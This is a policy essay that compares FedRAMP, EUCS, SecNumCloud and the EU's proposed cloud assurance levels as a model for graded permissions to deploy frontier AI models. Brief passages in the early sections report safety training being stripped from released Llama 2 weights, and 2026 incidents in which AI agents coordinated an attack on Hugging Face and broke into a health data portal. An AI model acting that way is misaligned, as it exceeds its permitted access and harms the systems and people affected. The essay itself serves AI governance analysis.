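# Tiered Cloud Security Certification as a Model for AI Deployment Permissions

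## What a certification tier is and what it could permit

Governments use tiered cloud security certification to decide which commercial computing services may handle public data. Each higher tier requires more evidence from the cloud company and allows its service to take on more sensitive work. The United States and France already certify cloud services, and the European Union has a draft scheme. The same method might also suit decisions about whether a company may deploy one of the most capable AI models, to whom, and in what form.

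Cloud computing means renting computing power over a network instead of owning the machines. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing on a proposed EU law, lists three kinds of service: infrastructure, where customers get virtual computers and install their own operating system; platforms, where they build and run their own applications; and finished applications, such as office software or videoconferencing. All three store the customer's files on machines that somebody else runs and most customers cannot inspect, so a government that wants to use these services needs some other reason to trust them.

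### How an agency comes to trust a cloud service

A US benefits agency that wants to keep claimants' case files with a commercial provider defines its own needs before it looks at any provider. *Initial Agency Authorization*, a guide from FedRAMP, the federal government's cloud security program, has officials write down the work, the users, the information, the data flows and the uses they will prohibit. The officials then assess how much harm would follow if outsiders read the files, if someone altered them, or if the service went down. That assessment determines whether the system's impact level is Low, Moderate or High.

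The impact level guides the choice of controls, which are specific security measures such as logging every administrator's actions. Agencies pick controls from the federal catalog in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2020) and adjust them to the job.

An independent assessor examines the provider's service against the scheme's requirements and writes up the results. If the results are satisfactory, the scheme issues a certification, which is a formal finding that the service meets the requirements. Every agency can reuse the evidence behind that finding, so the provider does not have to repeat the whole examination for each new customer.

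The benefits agency's staff read the evidence for several certified services. They check which features the certification covers and which tasks the agency must still do itself, such as connecting its login system or collecting the logs. They may run a short pilot with public data. They then configure the service and test their own setup. Finally, a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk for that particular use.

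Two distinctions in this process are important for AI. The first is between a requirement and assurance, which is the grounds for believing that a provider meets the requirement. For example, if a provider must log every administrator's actions, a signed statement from the provider gives a little assurance, an assessor's check of a random week of logs gives more, and a continuous feed of results gives more still. The requirement is the same in each case. Ross and Pillitteri similarly distinguish the strength of a security mechanism from the measure of confidence in it. FedRAMP now grades certifications by assurance alone and warns agencies not to read the grade as a security score. It explains that many providers with excellent security settle for a low grade because supplying the extra evidence would raise their government prices.

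The other distinction is between certification and authorization. A certification is a finding about a service, whereas an authorization is a decision, by someone responsible for the risk, that the service may do a given job. Two agencies can read the same evidence and decide differently. FedRAMP used to call its certifications "authorizations". Its *What's Changing in 2026* explains that the program dropped the word because far too many people, inside government and out, took it to mean "a blanket risk acceptance" on behalf of every agency.

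### Three cloud schemes

The US scheme for certifying cloud security is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). According to FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies*, the law and White House budget office policy require agencies to follow its rules when they use cloud services, but auditors and inspectors general, rather than FedRAMP, enforce this. Since July 2026, FedRAMP has sorted certifications into classes A to D by how much evidence the provider commits to supply.

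EUCS is the European Union's planned certification scheme for cloud services. It is part of a framework under which a company would certify once and its certificate would be recognized across the Union. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026) described a final draft of the scheme as still pending, after member states debated whether cloud certification should cover more than technical risks. The European Commission expects work to resume under a revised Cybersecurity Act that it proposed in January 2026.

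France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, runs the French scheme, SecNumCloud. ANSSI's *SecNumCloud pour les fournisseurs de services cloud* sets out technical, operational and legal requirements, including protection of customers' data from non-EU laws. According to LSTI, one of the scheme's assessors, an April 2026 decree requires the French state to host certain sensitive data with services that have passed.

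A certificate can be as short as ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025), a three-page document covering a cloud service from the Thales subsidiary S3NS. In it, ANSSI's director general finds that the service meets the rules, confirms the protection from foreign law, and sets a term of three years. The annex on conditions of use contains only a recommendation that customers follow the advice in an annex to the standard. SecNumCloud itself also has only one level of qualification.

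### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, able to write, program, reason and use software tools. The EU and the United States draw the boundary differently. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, US Executive Order 14409 uses a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities.

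Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. Developers of closed models therefore keep the weights on machines they control and let users send requests over a network, an arrangement called hosted access.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could help someone cause severe harm, or let the model cause it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) includes among these help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, persuasion, and a model's ability to copy itself without human help. Cyber capabilities have already affected a release. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026,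 described it as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had limited who could use it by May.

A safeguard limits what users can get from a model or what the model can do. Developers train models to refuse some requests, put filters around them, check who their customers are, and restrict the tools a model can operate. Safeguards added by training are in the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can remove them. Toh and Jain cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, whose weights Meta had published, for less than $200 of computing.

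### Forms of deployment

A developer can put a model to use in at least five ways, and a government could allow or refuse each separately. A permission scheme therefore needs more specific terms than "release."

| Form of deployment | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and automated systems | Change, restrict or shut down the model |
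| Vetted partners | Named organizations under contract | Monitor use, update safeguards, end access |
| General hosted access | Anyone who opens an account | The same, across a much larger and less familiar public |
| Agents on outside systems | Users who let the model act in websites, code or accounts | Stop the agent, though its past actions may stand |
| Released weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Nothing to copies that others already hold |

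Internal use belongs in the table because harm can start at that stage. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early case for licensing, pointed out that someone can steal or leak a model before its developer deploys it. US policy already includes access for vetted partners. Under Executive Order 14409, as FAS describes it, the government asks developers for up to 30 days of voluntary access to certain models before those models go to "trusted partners".

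Agents need a separate row because a model that acts can do damage without being asked to. Toh and Jain grade autonomy from 0 to 4. At 0, the system only answers prompts; at 1, it uses tools within a single turn, with a person confirming; at 2, it carries out plans with human checkpoints; at 3, it works for long periods with authority over external actions; and at 4, it can acquire resources, start other agents or modify its own deployment. Incidents in 2026 provided some evidence that the risks at the upper levels are real. FAS reports that hundreds of OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that another OpenAI agent got into the data portal of Australia's public health system.

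These forms cannot be ranked as neatly as cloud tiers. Evidence that qualifies a cloud service to hold the most sensitive files usually qualifies it to hold ordinary ones too. But a company might reasonably let a bank's security team run a model as an agent with wide authority while offering the public the same model only as a chat service. A permission would therefore have to specify separately who may use the model and how freely it may act. Releasing the weights raises a further problem, because copies already downloaded cannot be recalled even if a regulator withdraws the permission.

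### The proposal and its questions

In rough outline, a developer under a graded scheme for AI would apply to deploy a model in a stated form, to stated users, with stated safeguards. An assessor would examine the model and the developer, and someone with authority over the risk would then grant or refuse permission. Limited evidence might be enough for release to a few vetted partners, but general access would require more, and publishing the weights would require more still. The same model could be approved for hosted chat but not for use in agents.

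So far this is only an analogy, and it has to survive five questions:

- What sets the tier? An agency can look at the files it plans to upload. A developer has no such list, because the same model will serve schoolchildren, chemists and burglars.
- What evidence is enough? An assessor can see whether logs exist. To show that a model lacks some ability is harder, since a tester who fails to bring it out may simply have tried the wrong way.
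- Who can refuse? An agency refuses a cloud service by not using it. Stopping a private company from selling to the public takes legal power.
- How long does a permission last? Three years suits a data center better than a model that its developer may revise within weeks.
- How would applicants game it? A developer could go tier-shopping, which means choosing the tier, the scope, the assessor or the country that brings less scrutiny than the risk calls for.

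One weakness in applying the cloud model to AI concerns who accepts the risk. The official who authorizes a cloud service works for the agency that would have to deal with a breach. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) observes that when frontier models are stolen or misused, the public bears most of the harm. The developer cannot accept that risk on the public's behalf, and a customer has little reason to consider it.

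### Who has proposed something similar

A literature search in December 2026 found no proposal to transfer the whole cloud model to AI, from tiers and assessors to graded, renewable permission for public release. Several authors have borrowed parts of the model or arrived at similar parts through other approaches.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, an early paper, considered requiring licenses for deployment, development or both if the risks passed a high threshold. *Certified Safe* (2024) later set out an approval process for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, in which a hypothetical Federal AI Administration would approve each stage in turn, from the first idea to the period after deployment. Every developer would follow the same process, and one with less evidence to present could not get a more limited permission. IAPS's *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*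 drew on computer security for a different purpose, to help developers and policymakers find gaps in risk management.

FedRAMP already deals with frontier models indirectly. In August 2025 it began giving priority to cloud services that offer conversational AI to federal workers (FedRAMP, 2025). However, it examines only the service. Mitch and colleagues note that developers can reach government customers through an approved cloud without applying the full set of security controls to the environments where they build their models.

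Their proposal for filling that gap, a hypothetical plan called SecureAI Authorization, comes closest to applying the full cloud certification model to AI. A new FedRAMP office for AI would assign each model an impact level based on the data it will handle and the decisions it will inform: Low for personnel records, Moderate for law enforcement or critical infrastructure data, and High for Secret and Top Secret material. The developer would choose an accredited assessor, submit a security plan and receive an authorization for a set period, perhaps two years. Any major change to the model would require a new assessment.

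The plan has nearly every working part of the cloud model but a narrower purpose. It covers only models that federal agencies use, and developers opt in. Its requirements concern whether an intruder could steal or tamper with a model, not what a paying customer could do with it. A developer could hold the High authorization and still publish whatever it liked. The plan also has the FedRAMP office itself issue the authorization to operate, which merges two decisions that FedRAMP carefully separated a year later. A second option from Mitch and colleagues is mandatory and sorts developers into tiers by training compute, but the tier again determines how well a developer must guard its models. The regulator would halt deployment only as a remedy for security failures.

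A memo in the FAS publication proposes deliberately copying FedRAMP's separation of assessor and decision-maker and applying it to a single threshold. Under Executive Order 14409, the National Security Agency both helps set the classified tests and decides which models meet them. Under the memo's proposal, federally funded research centers would do the testing and report that a model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or remains undetermined. The agency's director would still make the decision.

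Toh and Jain's proposal is the closest to this model in how it grants permissions, though it cites no cloud scheme. It sets out three tiers of access overseen by regulators, for learning, exploration and frontier work, and places each system by its highest rating on any of four scales: capability, autonomy, the stakes of the field, and a combined measure of intended use and demonstrated safety. A cloud provider seeks a higher tier to win more sensitive work, whereas a model placed in a higher tier here reaches fewer people, because the tier measures danger. Evidence of safety can widen access within a tier, but no amount of it would let a developer publish the weights of a frontier model. A scheme modelled on cloud certification would have to adopt the same ban or state what evidence would be enough to lift it.

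## FedRAMP: grading by harm and grading by evidence

For most of its history, FedRAMP sorted cloud services by how much a security failure could harm a federal agency. In 2026 it began to sort them by how much evidence the provider supplies. Agencies still rate their own systems by harm, so an official choosing a cloud service now has to work out which evidence level fits the system's harm rating. Anyone designing a similar scheme for AI would have to decide whether to grade deployments by harm, by evidence, or by both.

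### Rating a system by harm

The harm scale comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal agencies. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199) names three kinds of failure: a loss of confidentiality (outsiders read the information), integrity (someone improperly changes or destroys it) or availability (authorized users cannot get to it). For each kind, an agency estimates the effect on its operations, its assets and individuals. The rating is Low if the effect would be limited, Moderate if serious, and High if severe or catastrophic.

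Applying those adjectives takes a good deal of judgment. FedRAMP (2017) lists major damage to an agency's operations, financial loss, and harm to individuals short of death or physical injury as examples of a serious effect. High ratings usually go to law enforcement, emergency, financial and health systems, where a failure could kill people or ruin them. Nearly 80% of the services that FedRAMP approved were Moderate, the middle of the three levels, so a buyer learns little from the rating about how those services differ.

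A companion standard, NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS 200)*, links the three steps to three lists of minimum controls. To find out which list applies, an agency reduces its ratings to one by using the high-water mark, the rule that a system takes the highest rating found in any of its parts. If the system holds several kinds of information, the agency first finds the highest confidentiality rating among them, and does the same for integrity and availability. It then takes the highest of the three results:

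overall impact level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

The benefits agency that wants to keep claimants' case files in the cloud might also store some public guidance there. Its ratings could look like this:

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public guidance | Low | Low | Low | |
| Case files | Moderate | Moderate | Low | |
| Whole system | Moderate | Moderate | Low | **Moderate** |
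| Whole system, after one change | High | Moderate | Low | **High** |

The change in the last row could happen just because an official notices that some case files give the new addresses of claimants who have fled violent partners. Disclosure could get someone killed, so the confidentiality rating of the case files would rise to High, which would raise the whole system's rating to High.

The result can seem excessive, because the High list in FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* calls for a standby site ready to take over essential work, even though an outage would still cause the claimants little trouble. Agencies can adjust that list to the job, but the rule requires them to start from it. The rule is blunt because one kind of failure often leads to another. An intruder who can alter the record of who has access (a failure of integrity) can add himself to it and read the files.

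An agency can also respond by dividing the system. FedRAMP encourages agencies to design systems so that each cloud service suits the sensitivity of the information it handles. The benefits agency could move the hidden addresses into a small High system and leave everything else at Moderate. This is good engineering if the two parts are really separate, but otherwise it is a way around the rule. Toh and Jain's tiers for AI follow the same rule, but a model is much harder to divide, because the same weights hold what it has learned about chemistry and cooking.

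The agency decides the final rating. Under FedRAMP's *Important Considerations*, a guide that predates the 2026 rules, a provider filled in a template based on the types of information it expected to handle, then had to check that its customers agreed. Officials differ in how much risk they will tolerate, and the same breach could embarrass one agency and stop another's work.

### From a rating to a list of controls

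FedRAMP's lists of controls, called baselines, draw on the NIST catalog, now in its fifth revision. FedRAMP's *Rev. 5 Transition Overview* (2023) lists 156 controls for the Low baseline, 323 for Moderate and 410 for High. In the example above, discovering the hidden addresses would add 87 controls by moving the system from Moderate to High. Guides to the fourth revision give different figures because Low then had 125 controls, and Moderate and High had more than they do now.

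System backup requirements get stricter from one FedRAMP baseline to the next. All three baselines in the guidance require the provider to back up users' information, the system's own information and its documentation, and to protect the copies. At Moderate, the provider must also encrypt the backups and test that they are readable and intact. At High, it must also restore selected functions from a sample of the backups as part of its emergency drills, keep copies of critical software in a separate building or a fire-rated container, and send backups to a second storage site on a set schedule.

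Some of these additions, such as encryption and the second site, protect the data directly. Others mainly make the provider's claims more believable. A trial restoration, for example, adds no immediate protection but shows whether the backups work. The harm-based baselines therefore raised requirements and assurance together, and a buyer could not tell from the label how much of each a higher rating had added.

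One FedRAMP baseline, called Tailored, did separate the controls a provider had to implement from the evidence it had to give. It was for simple applications that hold no personal information beyond login details. It had 156 controls, as many as the Low baseline, but assessors tested only 66 of them and the provider merely attested to the other 90. FedRAMP's present system applies that idea to the whole program.

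### The change to classes

Congress gave FedRAMP a new legal basis in 2022, and the White House budget office replaced the program's policy in July 2024. As FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* explains, the new policy directed FedRAMP to approve many more services and to automate the handling of assessments. It also said FedRAMP should not push companies into building separate versions of their products for the government. FedRAMP started a modernization program called 20x in early 2025. This led to the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June. The rules become mandatory for everyone on January 1, 2027.

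The rules replaced Low, Moderate and High as labels for cloud services with the letters A to D. FedRAMP had first proposed numbered levels. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Compliance 2026* says it chose letters instead because buyers might have confused the numbers with the Defense Department's own numbered impact levels.

A provider can now earn a class through one of two types of certification. The older type, Rev5, keeps the lists of NIST controls, and FedRAMP will stop taking new applications for it in June 2027. The newer type, 20x, uses Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of what a secure service achieves. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 in ten groups and marks five as optional. One reads, in full, "Modifications to the cloud service offering are logged and monitored." Another, on limiting each user and device to the resources they need, corresponds to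 more than fifty NIST controls.

The table combines the class rules from FedRAMP (2026) with their live version (FedRAMP, 2026), which includes the requirement for past results. It also adds FedRAMP's advice on suitable uses.

| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment by a FedRAMP-recognized assessor | Optional | Required | Required | Required |
| Automated checks for each indicator (20x) | Optional | At least one recommended | At least two required | At least four required |
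| Past results for the indicators (20x) | Optional | Recommended | Six months | 18 months |
| Controls on the list (Rev5) | No Rev5 version | 155 | 322 | 409 |
| Usually adequate for | Pilots and negligible risks | Most Low systems | Most Low and Moderate systems | Most systems at any level |

Applicants for Classes B, C and D all need an independent assessment from the previous three months, while Class A applicants don't need one. Under 20x, the indicators are also the same for all three upper classes. A provider therefore moves from B to D mainly by checking the same security measures in more ways, keeping longer records and reporting faster.

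For backups, one indicator is that the provider continually reviews whether they meet its recovery objectives, such as a limit on how much recent data could be lost. At Class B, a provider might have one program that checks each night whether the backup finished. At Class C, it could add a program that compares the age of the newest copy with the limit. A Class D provider would need at least two more, perhaps one that restores a sample file and another that compares the copies at two sites. All three providers could have equally good backups, but a customer of the Class D provider would have more reason to believe that its backups are good.

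Counting checks is an imperfect way to measure assurance. Four programs that read the same faulty log will all give the same wrong answer, so together they provide little more assurance than one. Some indicators are also hard to automate. One of the 46 concerns whether executives support the provider's security goals, and it is unclear what four automated tests of that would measure. There is little experience to go on, because FedRAMP had not yet piloted 20x at Class D when it launched the rules in June 2026. A new service may also enter Class C or D without the months of past results if it has the means to collect such results and agrees to do so.

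Under Rev5, the claim that a class measures only assurance is harder to defend. The control lists for Classes B, C and D are almost exactly the old Low, Moderate and High baselines, each one control shorter because FedRAMP dropped the requirement to keep a plan for fixing known weaknesses. A Rev5 provider at Class D must address more than twice as many controls as one at Class B, and many of the extra controls, such as a second storage site, are real protections.

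### How a provider enters at Class A

Class A is for companies that are new to federal work and already have evidence from another source, usually a SOC 2 Type II report. For this report, an independent accounting firm examines a company's controls and tests whether they worked over a period of months. A Type I report covers only the design of the controls on a single date. Many cloud companies already pay for SOC 2 reports because their business customers ask for them. FedRAMP also accepts an earlier FedRAMP assessment or one from GovRAMP, a similar program for state and local governments.

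The provider must have completed the outside process within the past 12 months. It submits the full report, documents showing that the audit engagement was genuine, and an estimated date for the next report. If the audit period ended some time ago, it may also submit a letter covering the time since then.

The SOC 2 report alone does not earn the certificate. The provider must also explain how it meets seven of the Key Security Indicators:

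- logging changes to the service
- restricting network traffic
- reviewing staff training
- automating the management of accounts
- using passwordless login, or strong passwords with phishing-resistant checks
- reviewing incident procedures
- encrypting or otherwise securing information

FedRAMP wants enough detail that reviewers don't have to search through the audit, and warns that answering "see SOC 2 report" is "not particularly helpful."

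After entry, FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) require the provider to report every three months on matters such as the vulnerabilities it has decided to accept, and either to list its reportable incidents or to attest that it had none. The provider must also send a final report on each reportable incident within three business days. The yearly assessment, however, follows the outside framework's rules, so FedRAMP still relies on somebody else's audit.

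FedRAMP acknowledges that the outside framework has limitations and treats Class A as temporary. A provider that wants long-term use by an agency must apply for a higher class and meet all of that class's rules, with no credit for the outside certificate. The limited evidence is tolerable because an agency that tries a service with a few staff and some public data risks little. An AI scheme could similarly accept an audit made for another purpose as grounds for a small pilot. However, even a small pilot of a frontier model can be high-risk, because if the model can help design a pathogen, a single user who wants to make one could cause a disaster.

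### Matching a class to a system

Providers choose their class, but an agency has to work out its impact level from the facts. A company that finds Class D too expensive can apply for Class B instead, and the rules only recommend that it give customers 120 days' notice. The change doesn't make the agency's files any less sensitive. For AI, a developer might reasonably choose how much evidence to supply and accept a narrower permission if it supplied less, but it should not be able to choose how dangerous its model is judged to be.

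The last row of the table is advice with many exceptions, and FedRAMP tells agencies not to treat the classes as one-for-one replacements for the impact levels. For example, Class C is adequate for some High systems if the agency adds compensating controls (measures that make up for what the service lacks).

The benefits agency might find that the best case-management service has only a Class C certificate. To use it for a High system, the agency could encrypt the hidden addresses before uploading them and keep the keys itself, so that a break-in at the provider would not reveal the addresses. Its official would record that measure in the authorization and explain why it was enough. But even a Class D certificate would not protect files that the agency itself left open to the wrong staff.

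### Why people still confuse the two scales

Despite the new labels, some readers still see the classes as a security ranking. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's compliance guide for clients, says that the classes "represent the level of security to be provided by the cloud service" and describes B, C and D as formerly Low, Moderate and High. This contradicts FedRAMP's own explanation. Sheppard Mullin's *Leveling Up* (2026), from another law firm, describes the draft rules on incidents using the looser phrase "cloud service classification levels."

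The lawyers' mistake is understandable. FedRAMP's guide to the new labels says that the classes indicate the depth of the information provided, not a product's "security level." But the same guide puts them under the heading "FedRAMP Certification Levels," lists Low, Moderate and High beside B, C and D, and recommends Class D for "high-stakes systems." Elsewhere FedRAMP writes "Class D (High)." MAD Security's *FedRAMP's Biggest Terminology Change in Years* says the old labels will appear in parentheses after the new ones until the end of 2026. Under Rev5, the control lists still contain more security requirements for higher classes.

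Some of the confusion may fade once the parentheses are gone. But an ordered scale on an official certificate encourages people to assume that the product with the top grade is the safest, even when the issuer says otherwise. A similar label on an AI model would reach a far less specialized audience. If a regulator gave a model a "Class D" for the quality of its evidence, the developer would probably advertise the grade without saying what it measured, and many users would take it to mean that the model was safe.

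### What each scale would miss in an AI permission

A permission based only on harm would ignore the quality of the evidence. Suppose two developers want to offer models with the same apparent ability to find software flaws. One submits a summary of its own tests, while the other has let outside specialists attack its safeguards for a month. Both get the same harm rating and therefore the same permission, so neither has a reason to pay for better testing. Weak tests could even be an advantage, because they may underestimate the danger and earn the model a lower harm rating.

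Permission based only on evidence would not reflect how much harm a model could do. A small company with a translation model and few documents would get a low grade, while a large developer whose model could assist a biological attack would get a high one if it supplied enough test results. A high grade could also accompany poor results. Four reliable automated checks could show conclusively that a filter lets through one harmful request in twenty, and this would still count as strong assurance under FedRAMP's method. The agency is supposed to read the results and decide.

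That last step makes it safe for FedRAMP to grade cloud services by evidence and leave out the stakes, because every agency has to assess the stakes before it uses a service. The public release of a model has no such step, so an AI scheme that borrowed only FedRAMP's classes would leave the stakes unassessed.

Of the existing AI proposals, Toh and Jain's comes nearest to using both scales. FedRAMP's own rules combine them in one place, the deadlines for reporting security incidents. A provider rates each incident from N1 (minimal effect on customers) to N5 (debilitating effect). As Davis Wright Tremaine explains, the deadline for the initial report depends on both that rating and the service's class. At Class D, the provider has 15 minutes to report an incident rated N3 or above. For an N1 incident at Class A or B, the limit is one business day. At Class A, FedRAMP recommends reporting the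 more serious incidents within six hours but does not require an initial report. A deployment permission could use a similar grid, with one axis for the danger of the model and the proposed form of access, and the other for the strength of the evidence. A developer with little evidence could still release a weak model widely, but it would need much more evidence to release a dangerous model as widely.

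## EUCS, SecNumCloud and the EU's sovereignty levels

EU law defines cybersecurity certification levels by the attackers a product or service should withstand. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, drafted EUCS to apply those levels to cloud services, but the scheme has been stalled for years because member states disagree about whether the top level should also depend on who controls the provider. A permission scheme for AI would face the same disagreement, since governments care about both what a frontier model can do and which country can switch it off.

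### Levels defined by the attacker

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 sets out how the Union creates certification schemes, each of which sets the requirements for one kind of product or service. The Act itself contains no security requirements for cloud services. A scheme can have up to three levels: basic, substantial and high. Article 52 of the Act, in the version on EUR-Lex (2025), specifies the kind of attacker each level should protect against and the minimum evaluation required.

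| Level | What the service should withstand | The least that evaluators must do |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Known basic risks of incidents and attacks | Review the technical documents |
| Substantial | Known risks, and attacks by people with limited skills and resources | Check for publicly known vulnerabilities and test that the security functions work correctly |
| High | State-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources | Make the same checks against the state of the art, and have testers try to break in |

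An evaluator checking a cloud service's login system at the basic level might only read the provider's description of how logins work. At the substantial level, the evaluator would also look for published flaws in the login software and confirm that it rejects people without the right credentials. At the high level, skilled testers would do penetration testing, which means trying to get in by any route they can find, perhaps by abusing the procedure for lost passwords.

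Under the law, the assurance level also determines who signs the certificate. A scheme may let providers assess themselves at the basic level, and those that do take responsibility for the result. At the high level, a national authority issues the certificate unless it delegates the task or approves each certificate issued by a private body.

The EU levels tie the evidence required to the stakes, whereas FedRAMP separated the two in 2026. The level has to fit the risk of the intended use, and a higher level brings both stricter requirements and a deeper evaluation. Both depend on the expected attacker, because a service that should withstand a skilled team needs better defenses and testers about as skilled as that team. This idea would transfer well to AI safeguards. A filter that stops curious teenagers may not stop a chemist who can spend a month on it, and a certificate could state which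 kind of attacker the testers imitated.

The minimum evaluation work transfers less well. An evaluator can test a login system against its designers' specification of what it should do in each case, but nobody has written such a specification for a model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The law allows substitute activities "with equivalent effect" where the standard ones are not appropriate, and an AI scheme would need to use them often.

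### How EUCS applied the levels

ENISA published its first full draft of EUCS in December 2020. LNE, a French testing and certification body, says the draft was inspired by national schemes such as SecNumCloud and uses the three levels set out in the law. The draft covered every kind of cloud service, from rented computers to finished applications, and offered renewable three-year certificates.

The draft set out requirements for each general level by topic, adding more at the higher levels. For example, the high level also required providers to monitor automatically whether backups were running as planned. The draft also required providers to disclose where they stored and processed data, so a customer whose files were in Virginia would have known this and could have decided whether to accept it.

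Much of this work is already in use. European standards bodies published CEN/TS 18026, a technical specification with the same three levels, and independent bodies can certify services against it. Under the cloud law now before the European Parliament, providers could use such a certificate as evidence until EUCS exists. The technical part of the scheme therefore did not cause the delay.

### The dispute over foreign law

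A provider can have excellent security and still have to hand over its customers' files. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, allows American authorities to order a company within their jurisdiction to produce data it controls, even if the data is in Europe. Penetration testing would not reveal this risk, because the authorities get the data through a legal order rather than a break-in.

Later drafts of EUCS added requirements for "immunity" from foreign law. A 2023 draft would have required providers at the strictest level to have their headquarters in the EU and to be free of non-EU control. A draft from early 2024 dropped those conditions and went back to requiring disclosure.

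France, supported by Italy and Spain, led the governments that wanted immunity. They argued that the highest label would mislead customers if a foreign court could override everything it certified. Opponents, including the Netherlands, Ireland and Sweden, feared that the rule would exclude the largest and often most capable providers from the highest label, raise prices and provoke a trade dispute. They also thought that elected governments should decide a political question openly instead of leaving it to a technical scheme. When the conditions were removed in 2024, Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Airbus and 15 other companies objected. Some of the companies that supported the rule sell cloud services themselves and would have gained customers from it.

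Other parts of the Cybersecurity Act made compromise harder. Once a European scheme covers a type of service, national schemes for the same services stop applying on a set date, though existing certificates remain valid until they expire. A purely technical EUCS could therefore have ended SecNumCloud and its ownership limits, so France had reason to prefer no European scheme. A scheme modelled on the French one would have extended those limits across the EU. Certification is voluntary under the Act, but the Commission must review at least every two years whether to make any scheme mandatory, so governments had to consider that EUCS certification might become a legal requirement.

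### Two proposals instead of one scheme

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the 2019 Cybersecurity Act. *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (European Commission, 2026) lists the "stalled implementation" of the certification framework among the problems to solve. By then the EU had adopted only one certification scheme, which dates from 2024 and is based on an international standard for evaluating product security.

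The proposal keeps certification voluntary, limits it to technical security, and would normally give ENISA one year to draft a scheme. Separate supply-chain rules would deal with suppliers from countries that pose cybersecurity concerns. The European Commission expects that EUCS can be finished on this basis, because another law would handle the question that blocked it.

The proposal makes one exception to this separation. It would phase high-risk suppliers out of mobile networks and bar assessors from certifying those suppliers' 5G products. A radio unit might pass every technical test and still be ineligible because of its maker. But the rule makes the maker's origin a condition of eligibility and does not imply that a unit from an approved country is technically more secure.

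The other law is the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed on June 3, 2026. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission calls technical certification "not suited for addressing sovereignty concerns". Sovereignty here means that European public bodies can keep their data private and their services running whatever a foreign government orders. The Commission worries that three non-EU companies hold over 70% of the European cloud market, while EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. Mondaq notes that a leading US AI model was abruptly suspended nine days after the Act was announced, which showed how a similar dependence could affect AI.

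### The four Union assurance levels

The proposal sorts cloud services for the public sector into four "Union assurance levels". Inside Global Tech, a blog from the law firm Covington, expects them to be a central political fight in the negotiations. The main tests are these:

| Level | Foreign control of the provider | Evidence of technical security | Other main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed, unless the foreign country makes providers report software flaws to it before anyone is known to have exploited them | Provider shows that it meets state-of-the-art standards | Provider, equipment and customer data in the EU, with exceptions if the customer requires them |
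| 2 | Allowed, if the provider prevents foreign access to data, foreign disruption and the enforcement of foreign sanctions | Certificate of at least "substantial" | Staff and technical support in the EU; source code audits for security-relevant foreign software |
| 3 | Barred, unless the Commission has approved the country | Certificate of at least "substantial" | Staff are EU citizens |
| 4 | Barred | Certificate of "high" | No foreign entity effectively controls the development of the software |

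A service must meet every test at the lower levels before it can reach a higher one. Providers assess themselves for level 1, while the upper three levels require an independent audit and recognition by a national authority.

As with FedRAMP's impact levels, the customer's work determines the level it needs. Governments would identify the public activities that help preserve public order, in fields such as health, energy, justice and defense, and assign each to level 2, 3 or 4. They would consider how sensitive the data is and what would happen if a foreign state read it or interrupted the service. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, expects the most sensitive uses, including defense and national security, to need level 4. Other public bodies would use services recognized at level 1. A buyer could depart from these rules if no suitable service or bid existed or if the cost were disproportionate.

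Levels 2 and 3 require the same technical certificate. They differ mainly in who may control the provider and who may work for it, so a level 3 service may be no harder to hack than a level 2 service. Only the step to level 4 also raises the certificate required. Two EU laws would then use "assurance level" to mean different things, and a buyer who mistook level 3 for a security grade would repeat the error of the law firm that misread FedRAMP's classes.

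The exception at level 3 depends partly on trade policy. To approve a country, the Commission would check that it protects personal data adequately and cannot force a provider to cut off service. The country would also have to keep its market open to EU cloud services and give them equivalent access to public contracts. If the country later closed its market, the Commission would have to reconsider the approval, and the country's providers could lose level 3 even if nothing in their data centers had changed.

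The minimum technical requirements also vary for now, so two services could hold the same Union level after quite different examinations. Until EUCS exists, national schemes take its place, and where a country has none, the provider must show that it meets the highest standards under applicable EU law.

Critics disagree about whether the levels are too strict or too lax. According to the European Parliament's research service, several EU organizations support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, argue that the proposal is more likely to preserve the status quo. They estimate that about 70% of public sector activities would stay at level 1 without a full assessment of the risks. They add that level 2 leaves room for "sovereign cloud" offers from big US companies, and that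 the tests cover software but exclude hardware. Both criticisms could be correct, because the proposal could shut US-owned providers out of the most sensitive contracts and still leave them most of the market.

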